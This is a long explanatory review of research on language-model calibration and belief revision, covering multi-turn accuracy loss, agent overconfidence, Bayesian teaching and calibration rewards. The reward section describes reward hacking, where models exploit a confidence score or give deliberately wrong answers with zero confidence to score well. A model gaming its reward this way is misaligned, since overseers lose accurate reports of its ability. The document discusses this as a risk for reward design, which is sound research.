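| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 → 68 | 97 → 44 | 98 → 36 | 90 → 64 |
| o3 | 86 → 53 | 92 → 35 | 90 → 60 | 82 → 63 |

The scoring favoured the split version, because a model could answer after every message and got credit for its best attempt. The setup gave models no warning that more information was coming, but adding one raised scores by only about 1%. Scores for the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, fell about as much as those for the others.

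Laban and colleagues divide the loss into a drop in aptitude and a rise in unreliability. Aptitude, their measure of ability, is the 90th percentile of a model's scores on repeated runs of one instruction. Unreliability is the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Splitting the instructions lowered aptitude by 16% and raised unreliability by 112%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the 90th percentile fell from 83 to 71 and the 10th percentile from 70 to 20.

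This division is less informative than it looks, because four of the six tasks are pass-or-fail. A model that passes in six of ten runs has a 90th percentile of 100 and a 10th percentile of 0, so its whole loss counts as a loss of reliability. The result does show that the models usually had the skill they needed, since they often solved the same split task in another run. Even with the temperature set to 0, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini still had an unreliability of around 30 points, because a small difference in an early reply can change everything that follows.

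Laban and colleagues looked for causes and found that models answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then built on their wrong answers. A seventh task supports this explanation. They asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to translate a document that arrived two sentences at a time, and neither model did appreciably worse than with the whole document. Answering early did no harm in this task because new sentences don't make an earlier translation wrong.

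Another of their tests gives nearly direct evidence of premature commitment. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 91 when it got all the pieces in one message and 59 when they came one at a time. Adding a last message that repeated every piece and told the model its earlier answers were wrong raised the score to 77. GPT-4o then had the same information as in the single message, so the earlier conversation in its prompt probably caused the remaining 14-point loss.

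Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested this by editing finished conversations. They first repeated the comparison on five models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. The loss from splitting the instructions depended on the task and the model, and models that scored higher with whole instructions did not always lose less. The researchers then replaced all of a model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write the final answer again. Scores rose by only 2.7 points out of 100 on average. The model's own replies therefore seem to do limited harm in a typical conversation, although deleting them also removes any correct partial work. Some of the loss may instead come from difficulty combining facts spread over several messages.

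A single reply can have a much larger effect. In 237 conversations where splitting had clearly hurt the result, Li and colleagues replaced one earlier reply at a time. Most replacements changed nothing, but in 64% of the conversations at least one improved the score. That percentage is somewhat inflated, because each conversation got about six attempts and a rerun can succeed by luck. Rerunning some of Qwen3-14B's conversations unedited showed that luck did not explain the whole gain.

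Newer models still have the problem, though to a lesser degree. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that when Laban's team reran the test on GPT-5 and later models, the loss was 33% instead of 39%, and only 10% to 20% for some models on Python. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), models could look up documents before answering. GPT-5.6 Luna scored highest on both whole and split questions, but its score was still 5.4 points lower on the split ones. *ToolTurns* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 74.7% on opening requests to 68.6% on second follow-ups. This drop is weak evidence about early guesses, because the follow-ups were different tasks and the automatic judge did not have access to some of the earlier evidence.

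*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes poor multi-turn performance to a mismatch between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than to a lack of ability. This explanation fits the small loss of aptitude and is largely compatible with Laban and colleagues' account. A model that answers an incomplete request has to guess what the user wants, and the harm comes when it keeps that guess after the user has said more.

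### Agreement between runs

Operators often run an agent several times and trust the answer if the runs agree. Mehta and Datta's experiments show why this can fail. They gave Llama 3.1 70B search tools and ran it ten times on each of 100 questions from HotpotQA, a test whose harder questions require combining facts from several documents. They compared the model's activations at the fourth step across the ten runs, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. They then checked whether similar activations went with stable behaviour, meaning little variation in the number of steps between runs.

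Questions with more similar activations tended to have less variable runs, with a correlation of −0.35. Similarity accounts for about 12% of the differences between questions in how much their runs varied. Mehta and Datta also found a negative correlation in Qwen 2.5 72B and Phi-3 Medium, and on a second set of questions.

Much of the link is explained by the runs having read the same documents. Similarity between the retrieved texts predicted stability better than the activations did, with a correlation of −0.63. After Mehta and Datta controlled for this similarity, the activations predicted almost nothing. The link was also absent on the harder half of the questions.

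Similar activations did not indicate a correct answer either. Mehta and Datta compared 62 questions that the agent nearly always got right with 21 that it nearly always got wrong while mostly repeating one answer. Average similarity was 0.90 for the questions it got right and 0.93 for those it got wrong, a difference that chance could easily produce. Some of the answers marked wrong may have been correct but worded differently, since the agent's accuracy was 70% under strict grading and 92% under a looser grader in a later experiment. This makes the comparison less certain, but it does not show that agreement is a good test of correctness.

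Runs of one model are not independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent advisers. Suppose ten independent advisers are each right 70% of the time on a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely beforehand. If all ten agree, the odds that they are right are about 4,800 to 1. But if ten runs all rely on one misleading document, the other nine add no evidence to the first, and the odds are still 7 to 3. Disagreement is more useful, because it shows that at least one run is wrong.

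Making an agent more consistent doesn't necessarily make it more accurate. Mehta and Datta added an instruction at the third step to commit to one strategy. Step counts varied 28% less than with neutral text of the same length, but the agent was right 90.8% of the time, compared with 92.3% with nothing added. The experiment can't show that the agent ever committed too early, because nobody observed a run rejecting evidence that would have corrected it.

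### Confidence that grows during the work

An agent should also revise its estimate of whether it will succeed. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested whether models do this by offering them nine contracts, one after another, to write Python functions. For each contract, the model stated its probability of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it earned $1 for a correct function and lost $1 for a faulty one. Earlier contracts and their results stayed in the prompt.

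As in the exam with a penalty of 1, a model maximizes its expected profit by accepting a contract whenever its probability of success is above 0.5. Barkan and colleagues chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them. Over nine contracts, a model would earn nothing on average by accepting them all, and $4.50 by accepting only those it could complete.

Every model was overconfident at the start and, despite its failures, still predicted success more than half the time at the end. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to decline contracts, and by the fifth one it accepted about half the time. Its profits rose, although it had become no better at telling which tasks it could solve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. The models' choices mostly fit the probabilities they stated, so the losses came from wrong estimates of their own ability. Barkan and colleagues switched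 reasoning off here because a reasoning model could have solved the task before stating its confidence.

The longer test did include reasoning models. Ten models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, tried to fix bugs in real software from SWE-Bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls per task. After each call, the model estimated the probability that it would succeed. If these estimates were calibrated, their average at each step over all 499 tasks would equal the final success rate.

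All the Claude Sonnet models started out overconfident, and their average confidence rose as they worked. It first rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, then rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail. As a result, their estimates became better at separating successes from failures in the early steps, but by the later steps they were worse at it than at the start. Only GPT-4o became much less overconfident as it worked. The reasoning models did no better than the others.

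We would expect this if agents treated their own progress as evidence that they were on the right track, but the experiment can't confirm the cause. The models gave their estimates in the same conversation as the work, so they could also have anchored on their previous estimates. Several Sonnet models were much better at judging their work when asked to reflect on it after submitting it, which suggests that they had usable evidence earlier but did not use it. All ten models are behind those in use in late 2026.

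### Rigid choices and confident captures

Games with repeated choices make it easier to see whether a model sticks with its first option. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) gave DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 a two-armed bandit, a standard task for studying when to try an alternative. The models chose between two planets 100 times in search of gold, with all earlier choices and results listed in the prompt.

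When each planet gave gold 25% of the time, the models nearly always tried planet X first and soon settled on one planet. With the least random sampling settings, the models chose the same planet at least 80 times out of 100 in 90% to 97% of runs. After finding nothing, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 switched planets only 3% of the time, and GPT-4.1 switched 9% of the time.

This rigidity did not reduce the models' gold, because the planets were equally good. When planet X gave gold 75% of the time and Y 25%, the models with their better settings collected about 73 or 74 pieces, close to the average of 75 from always choosing X. But X was also the planet they favoured from the start. A version with Y as the better planet would show whether they can abandon a bad first choice, but Wang and colleagues did not report one. The models also had to answer with a single token, so they could not reason in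 writing. Raising the temperature made Gemini 2.5 switch more often, but its gold fell to 50 pieces because it switched at random rather than when it had reason to doubt its choice.

Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, studied a model's beliefs in a chess variant where each player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece, and capturing the opponent's royal piece wins the game. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was. The table counts captures of pieces to which the model had given a probability above 0.5 of being royal.

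| | Confident captures | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 62 | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 14 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, larger token limit | 10 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 4 |

Flash-Lite's result is extreme, but it also did worst in ConfidenceBench, so general overconfidence explains part of the result. The other samples are too small to rank the models reliably. The count is also biased towards errors, because a correct capture ends the game but a model can try again after a wrong one.

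The royal piece may have been impossible to identify. Joshi found that no method he tried, including a program with access to the game's internal state, reliably beat spreading the probability evenly over the opponent's pieces. The models' mistake was therefore to state high confidence when the evidence supported almost none. The prompt gave each model its past moves but not its past estimates, so the study shows that the models were overconfident when they acted, but not whether an early guess caused this. Checking only whether a model won would miss the mistake. In one game, Flash-Lite gave no probability to the square that held the royal piece, captured the piece there for ordinary tactical reasons, and won.

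### Checks an operator can run

An operator can make the agent record its credences at each step and the evidence behind every change. The record should include searches that found nothing. Suppose the outage assistant starts with a credence of 0.30 in a faulty release, 0.30 in a database fault and 0.40 in something else. Suppose also that the last two explanations each produce the log error 20% of the time and the memory climb 25% of the time.

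| Evidence so far | Release | Database | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Log error | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Log error, no memory climb | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.36 |

Each change has a stated reason, so an engineer can see if the credence in the release rises between two steps without new evidence. Over many tasks, the operator can compare the average credence at each step with the share of tasks on which the agent was right. If the average increasingly exceeds that share as the tasks go on, the agent shows the pattern Barkan and colleagues found in the Sonnet models. Asking for the credence in a separate copy of the conversation is safer, because the agent then does not read its own estimate at the next step.

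The record should keep rival explanations listed even when they look unlikely. An assistant that deleted the database fault when its probability was 0.16 could not return to it after finding that memory use had not climbed, though by then the probability would have risen to 0.27. For each rival, the assistant can name an observation that would favour it over the leading explanation. If it has made none of those checks, its confidence in the leading explanation may only reflect where it has looked. Naming the checks also guards against stopping the questions too early.

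Before an action that is high-stakes or hard to undo, the operator can start a new conversation with only the task, the raw log lines and the test results. This leaves out the first agent's conclusions and its earlier answer, which models tend to defend when they can see it. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to summarize everything they have told it, then take that summary to a new chat. An operator should check the summary against the original messages, because the model may present its own assumptions as things the user said.

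If the new run reaches a different conclusion, the operator knows that the existing evidence doesn't settle the question and can look for evidence that would. Reaching the same conclusion is weak support for it, because both runs used only the evidence the first agent chose to collect. So the new run should be able to make its own checks, starting with those the first agent skipped.

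## Training models to state and revise uncertainty

Unlike the checks an operator runs, training can change how a model states and revises its credences, but the result depends on what the training treats as a good output. Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which rewards guessing, as the same scoring does on most tests. It ignores stated confidence, so a model gets the same score whether it states 0.6 or 1. When Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B this way on mathematics, its average confidence on competition problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and it became more overconfident.

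### Imitating a Bayesian reasoner

Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, trained models to copy a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. In their task, an assistant recommends flights to a simulated user over five rounds. In each round, the assistant sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one, and the user then reveals which flight they wanted. The user never states any preferences, so the assistant has to infer them from these choices.

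For each of the four flight features, a user prefers high or low values, strongly or weakly, or has no preference. This gives 624 types of user, excluding the one with no preferences at all. That is few enough for a program called the Bayesian Assistant to keep a credence for each type. It starts with equal credences. If the user picks an expensive nonstop flight over a cheap one with two stops, it rules out every type that would have chosen differently. It then recommends the flight that is best on average over the remaining types.

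After each round, Qiu and colleagues tested the assistant on 100 new sets of three flights. The Bayesian Assistant matched the user's choice 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five, compared with 33% for guessing. Gemini 1.5 Pro reached 51% after five rounds, and people who played the assistant reached 47%. Three smaller models barely beat guessing and hardly improved after the first round. For one of them, Gemma 2 9B, neither reasoning step by step nor playing 30 rounds instead of five made much difference.

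Qiu and colleagues then trained the three smaller models on 6,240 example conversations, in two versions. In one version, the assistant had access to the user's preferences from the start and always recommended the right flight. In the other, the Bayesian Assistant made the recommendations, including its wrong guesses in early rounds.

| Accuracy after five rounds | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Trained on the Bayesian Assistant |
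|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Guesses probably teach more because the correct answer in an early round depends on preferences the conversation has not yet revealed. Suppose that after one choice, 60% of the possible users would pick flight A, 30% flight B and 10% flight C. The Bayesian Assistant recommends A, so a single example shows the model which flight the evidence supports. In the other set of conversations, where the assistant is always right, it recommends B or C four times in ten on the same evidence. With enough similar examples, a model could average these answers and learn that A is the best guess, but few of the 6,240 conversations are much alike. Those conversations also never show the assistant making a reasonable mistake and adjusting.

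Qiu and colleagues tested two other explanations on Gemma. The first was that wrong answers help by keeping a model from fitting its training examples too closely. They replaced 40% of the correct answers with random wrong ones, which is about how often the Bayesian Assistant errs. Gemma then reached only 45%, so the benefit depends on which mistakes the assistant makes. The second explanation was that the Bayesian Assistant passed on a correct prior, since its equal credences matched the way the study drew its users. When the assistant started from a prior opposed to Gemma's own assumptions, Gemma still reached 66%, compared with 61% for training on correct answers.

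These results favour, but do not prove, the explanation based on the visible evidence. If noise in the correct answers were the whole problem, more examples should help, but Qiu and colleagues report no significant improvement from adding them.

The skill carried over to tasks outside the training. In hotel recommendations, models that had copied the Bayesian Assistant reached 59% to 66% accuracy, compared with 48% to 56% for models that had copied correct answers and 36% to 41% for models with no extra training. A harder test used real products from an online shop, with preferences such as "machine washable" that are too varied for an exact Bayesian program. Accuracy there was 69% to 73% after copying the Bayesian Assistant, 61% to 66% after copying correct answers, and 43% to 59% with no extra training. Models trained directly on shopping reached 81% to 84%, so copying the Bayesian Assistant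 on flights gave between half and two thirds of the gain from training on shopping.

With 500 real people as users, the untrained models started well, because most people want cheap flights, but did not improve from round to round. The trained models did improve, and those trained to copy the Bayesian Assistant consistently beat those trained to copy correct answers. They clearly beat the untrained models only in some model families. They also beat the Bayesian Assistant, probably because it treats every choice as certain evidence. Real people sometimes choose against their stated preferences, and one such choice makes the assistant permanently rule out the correct type.

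These tasks show no loss of accuracy from the training, but they can't show whether the models got worse at unrelated work.

### Whether the models hold the beliefs they copy

A model could learn to recommend the right flights without forming a belief about the user. Qiu and colleagues therefore asked the models to rate the user's preferences on a scale of 1 to 5, and calculated which flight those ratings implied. After Bayesian teaching, the implied flight matched the recommended one 81% of the time for Gemma and Llama, up from 46% for Gemma and 32% for Llama. For Qwen it matched only 35% of the time. Qwen recommended flights well when asked directly, but its ratings were almost useless for choosing them.

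A model can also learn to state preferences more accurately than it uses them. Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma only to state the preferences to which the Bayesian Assistant gave the highest probability. Flights chosen by calculation from Gemma's ratings of those preferences were then right 79% of the time, but its direct recommendations were right only 55% of the time. Training on both the preferences and the recommendations raised both figures to almost 80%. A developer who wants a model to report its beliefs and also act on them should therefore train it to do both.

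*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examines the models that Qiu and colleagues trained, mainly Gemma. It compares each model's choices with the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations rather than with the user's choices. The model trained on the Bayesian Assistant agreed with it in 84% of cases, and the model trained on correct answers in 69%. The model trained on correct answers also made less sensible mistakes. When it disagreed with the Bayesian Assistant, it gave an average probability of 48% to the Assistant's second choice and 26% to its last, compared with 52% and 17% for the model trained on the Assistant.

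Probes could read credences about the user's preferences from the middle layers of both models. After four rounds, the average KL divergence from the Bayesian Assistant's credences was 0.25 for the model that had copied the Assistant and 0.40 for the other model.

A probe can find information that a model doesn't use, so Tsvilodub and colleagues also altered the activations to see whether the recommendations changed. They averaged the activations from 500 conversations that strongly indicated a particular preference, such as one for cheap flights, and mixed this average into the activations for other conversations. A model that acts on the inserted belief should change its recommendation exactly when the Bayesian Assistant would. The score for this test gives equal weight to cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it should not, so a model that ignored the belief would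 score about 0.5. The Bayesian-taught model scored 0.77, and the model trained on correct answers scored 0.52.

Swapping beliefs between the two models had a partial effect. Activations from the Bayesian-taught model raised the other model's score from 0.52 to 0.61, and activations from the other model lowered the Bayesian-taught model's score from 0.77 to 0.61. Tsvilodub and colleagues conclude that Bayesian teaching improves both a model's beliefs and how it turns them into choices. However, a swap can't fully distinguish these two improvements, because the models were trained separately and may encode the same belief slightly differently, which would make a transplanted belief less effective.

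In a further test that avoids that problem, Tsvilodub and colleagues had a program calculate the best flight from the credences that the probes found in each model. Agreement with the Bayesian Assistant rose from 0.84 to 0.86 for the Bayesian-taught model and from 0.69 to 0.78 for the other, so the gap between them shrank from 0.15 to 0.08. By this measure, about half of the advantage of Bayesian teaching comes from better beliefs and half from better use of them. The split is rough because the probes were trained on the Bayesian Assistant's credences, so some of the inference may have happened in the probes rather than in the models.

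### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Bayesian teaching needs a program that can calculate the correct posterior for the training task. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use a signal that needs only the correct answer to each question. The model reasons, answers, analyses its own uncertainty and states a confidence q. It then receives

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

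where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The term subtracted is the Brier score. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

For a given answer, the expected reward is highest when q equals p, so the model does best by stating the true probability that it is right. The expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. If p is 0.7, the expected reward is 0.49 when the model states 0.7 and 0.40 when it states 1. Under the ordinary reward, it would be 0.7 whatever the model stated.

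The combined reward needs to include correctness because a model rewarded only for its Brier score could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Under the combined reward, that answer earns 0, while an honest answer with some chance of being right earns more on average. The biological training that improved Qwen3's revisions could safely use the Brier score alone because the researchers chose the hypotheses and the model could not swap them for easier ones.

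The log score does not work in place of the Brier score, although it is also proper. An honest model would then expect to earn

p + p × ln(p) + (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

which is −0.19 when p is 0.5. The deliberately wrong answer still earns 0, so it pays better whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that their result extends to other proper scores as long as the penalty is bounded. *On the effectiveness of reward functions* bears this out: *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that badly designed rewards led models to exploit the confidence score, and that accuracy suffered mostly on harder questions.

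Damani and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 7B on HotpotQA questions, two thirds of which were missing one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them. In a separate run, they trained the same model on mathematics. They tested each trained model on the subject it had trained on and on five or six other question sets.

| | Accuracy, trained subject | ECE, trained subject | Accuracy, other questions | ECE, other questions |
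|---|---|---|---|---|
| **HotpotQA** | | | | |
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| **Mathematics** | | | | |
| Before training | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Correctness reward | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
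| Correctness reward, separate confidence model | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
| Calibration reward | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |
| Calibration reward after a warm-up | 72.2% | 0.08 | 43.8% | 0.18 |

Accuracy on the trained subject was less than one percentage point lower with the calibration reward than with the ordinary reward. On other questions, it was 2.3 points higher after training on HotpotQA and 1.6 points lower after training on mathematics. In the warm-up, the model first imitated 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1. This gave the best calibration but left the model less accurate on other questions than before any training, possibly because the imitation erased earlier skills.

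A second model trained only to judge the first model's answers was almost as well calibrated as the calibration reward on the trained subject. On mathematics, it matched the calibration reward used without a warm-up. The calibration reward has a clearer advantage on other questions, and it needs only one model. Even so, an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.21 on unfamiliar questions is large. On those questions, the model also gave confidences that added up to more than 1 for answers that could not all be right.

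Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than from writing about uncertainty. On HotpotQA, prompting the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the calibration reward had an ECE of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis. Keeping the analysis lowered this to 0.03 but lengthened the output from 113 tokens to 249.

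### Later versions of the calibration reward

Ma and colleagues found a larger loss of accuracy when they applied the same reward to Qwen3-8B. They argue that training for accuracy and training for calibration pull an overconfident model in opposite directions. This is compatible with the proof that the best strategy is both accurate and calibrated, because the proof concerns where training should end up and the conflict they describe arises during training.

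Suppose a model has two ways of reasoning about a problem. The better one is right 60% of the time, but the model states a confidence of 0.95 after using it. The worse one is right 55% of the time, and the model states a confidence of 0.55. The formula gives an expected reward of 0.24 for the better reasoning and 0.30 for the worse, so training favours the less accurate method because its stated confidence matches its accuracy.

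Ma and colleagues remove the conflict by applying the reward for correctness only to the tokens of the reasoning and answer, and the reward for calibration only to the tokens that state the confidence. They also make the calibration target less noisy by combining the result of each attempt with the model's success rate over several attempts. If the model succeeds in five of eight attempts at a question, its success rate of 0.625 is a better guide to its chances than the 1 or 0 from a single attempt. Across five mathematics tests, this method matched the accuracy of the ordinary reward and scored 4.3% above the combined reward. The model's ECE fell from 0.435 before training to 0.128. Damani and colleagues, using an older model, found that the combined reward caused almost no loss of accuracy on the subjects they trained on, so the loss seems to depend on the model and the questions.

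Other researchers have changed what the reward applies to. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reads the confidence from the model's output probabilities, because stated numbers are coarse. This also lets the training adjust the probabilities directly, instead of sampling a number and scoring it. *RL-ARC* (2026) has the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewards calibrated confidence at each step of text games and simulated shopping, and compares the results with a baseline that uses only the step number and the length of the output. Any test of an agent's confidence should include such a baseline, because an agent that is still working after many steps is often failing, and a model could learn to lower its confidence over time without judging its work.

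### Predicting one's own accuracy

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict, before answering, how likely they were to get a multiple-choice question right. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the models answered without reasoning. The training target was the probability that the model gave to the correct option. The test questions came from topics left out of the training, such as ophthalmology.

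The correlation between the models' confidence and their accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 afterwards. Some of the gain may come from a change in how confidence was measured, because the untrained models stated a number, while the trained models' confidence came from a probe.

Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with the consistency of each model's answers. Consistency is 0 when a model spreads its probability evenly over the options and 1 when it puts all of it on one option, whether or not that option is right. On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence correlated at 0.99 with its accuracy. On medical questions, its confidence correlated at 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. The other models showed the same general pattern. The less a question resembled the training data, the more closely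 confidence followed consistency instead of accuracy.

Confidence based on consistency can hide confident errors. Suppose a model puts 97% of its probability on one of four options and 1% on each of the others. The consistency is 0.88 whether the favoured option is right or wrong, so the confidence is also the same, although the model's accuracy is 0.97 in one case and 0.01 in the other. In the medical test, many questions that Qwen3.5-9B reliably got wrong received high confidence. The trained model never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its accuracy on many questions was far lower.

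Such confidence can still be well calibrated. If a model is right on 85% of the questions where its answers are this consistent, then 0.85 is the correct confidence for that group. But an operator who sends only answers below 0.80 to a human reviewer will miss all the errors in the group, and asking the model again won't reveal them.

Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect these errors from its internal signals. Its training text contains falsehoods, and a firmly learned falsehood can produce the same internal signal as a truth. On questions close to the training data, the model has another source of information, because training against an answer key has in effect shown it which types of question it gets wrong. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) notes that a model cannot compute its own accuracy without an external source of truth. To catch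 confident errors on unfamiliar subjects, an operator therefore needs outside evidence, such as a document search or a test that runs the model's code.

The models in this study were small and could not reason before answering. Reasoning might reveal some errors by leading to a contradiction. The result still suggests a possible explanation for the calibration reward's mixed performance on unfamiliar questions. If confidence followed consistency, average calibration on those questions would improve, but the firmly held errors would remain. Nobody has yet tested whether models trained with that reward work this way.

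Yax and colleagues trained the models only to predict accuracy, and the adjusted models could no longer answer questions. A developer would have to run the original model for the answer and the adjusted copy for the confidence estimate. This would not reduce accuracy, but each question would need two runs.

### When to keep and when to change a belief

None of these methods directly rewards a model for revising correctly at each step. In *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, BeliefTrack, that makes such a reward possible. The model gets a list of hypotheses and must say which remain possible after each new piece of evidence, and a program checks its answer.

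The two tasks are to find the fault in an electrical circuit from instrument readings and to discover a rule about sets of three numbers. In the second task, suppose the candidate rules include "the numbers ascend" and "the sum is greater than 10", and the model learns that 3, 8, 1 fits the rule. It should drop the first candidate and keep the second. If the model later receives a correction that 3, 8, 1 does not fit, it should restore the first candidate and drop the second.

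BeliefTrack measures three failures. A failed stay occurs when the model changes the list even though the new evidence only repeats information it already had. A failed update occurs when the list is wrong after a correction. A failed isolation occurs when the model gets the list right on the evidence alone but wrong when the conversation also contains irrelevant pressure, such as flattery, an appeal to authority or a tight deadline.

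The reward is the number of hypotheses that appear in both the model's list and the correct one, divided by the number that appear in either. If three hypotheses remain possible and the model lists only two of them, the reward is 2/3. Xu and colleagues trained two models on one task at a time, using only repeated evidence and corrections. The table gives the failure rates of the newer model, Qwen3.5-9B.

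| | Rules: stay | Rules: update | Rules: isolation | Circuits: stay | Circuits: update | Circuits: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47% | 60% | 84% | 43% | 63% | 95% |
| Prompt explaining how to track beliefs | 49% | 69% | 81% | 47% | 64% | 81% |
| Trained on rules | 6% | 8% | 19% | 20% | 21% | 35% |
| Trained on circuits | 31% | 34% | 42% | 12% | 16% | 16% |

Describing the correct procedure in a prompt hardly helped, but training on either task also reduced failures on the other. The models also became better at ignoring irrelevant pressure, which the training never included. Xu and colleagues found no real loss of general ability. Both models scored slightly higher on school mathematics and at most 0.4 points lower on a broad test of knowledge.

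The failure rates are higher than the share of single answers that are wrong, because a case counts as failed if any of several repeated runs fails. The isolation figures for this model also come from only 43 cases per task. Transfer between two puzzles that both list every hypothesis is weaker evidence than transfer from flights to shopping.

BeliefTrack also tests only whether a model can identify which hypotheses remain possible, so a model could pass every test and still assign bad probabilities to them. And it treats every appeal to authority as noise, although a correction from a reliable source is evidence in ordinary conversation. Xu and colleagues warn that a model that filters out too much could stop responding to legitimate feedback from users.
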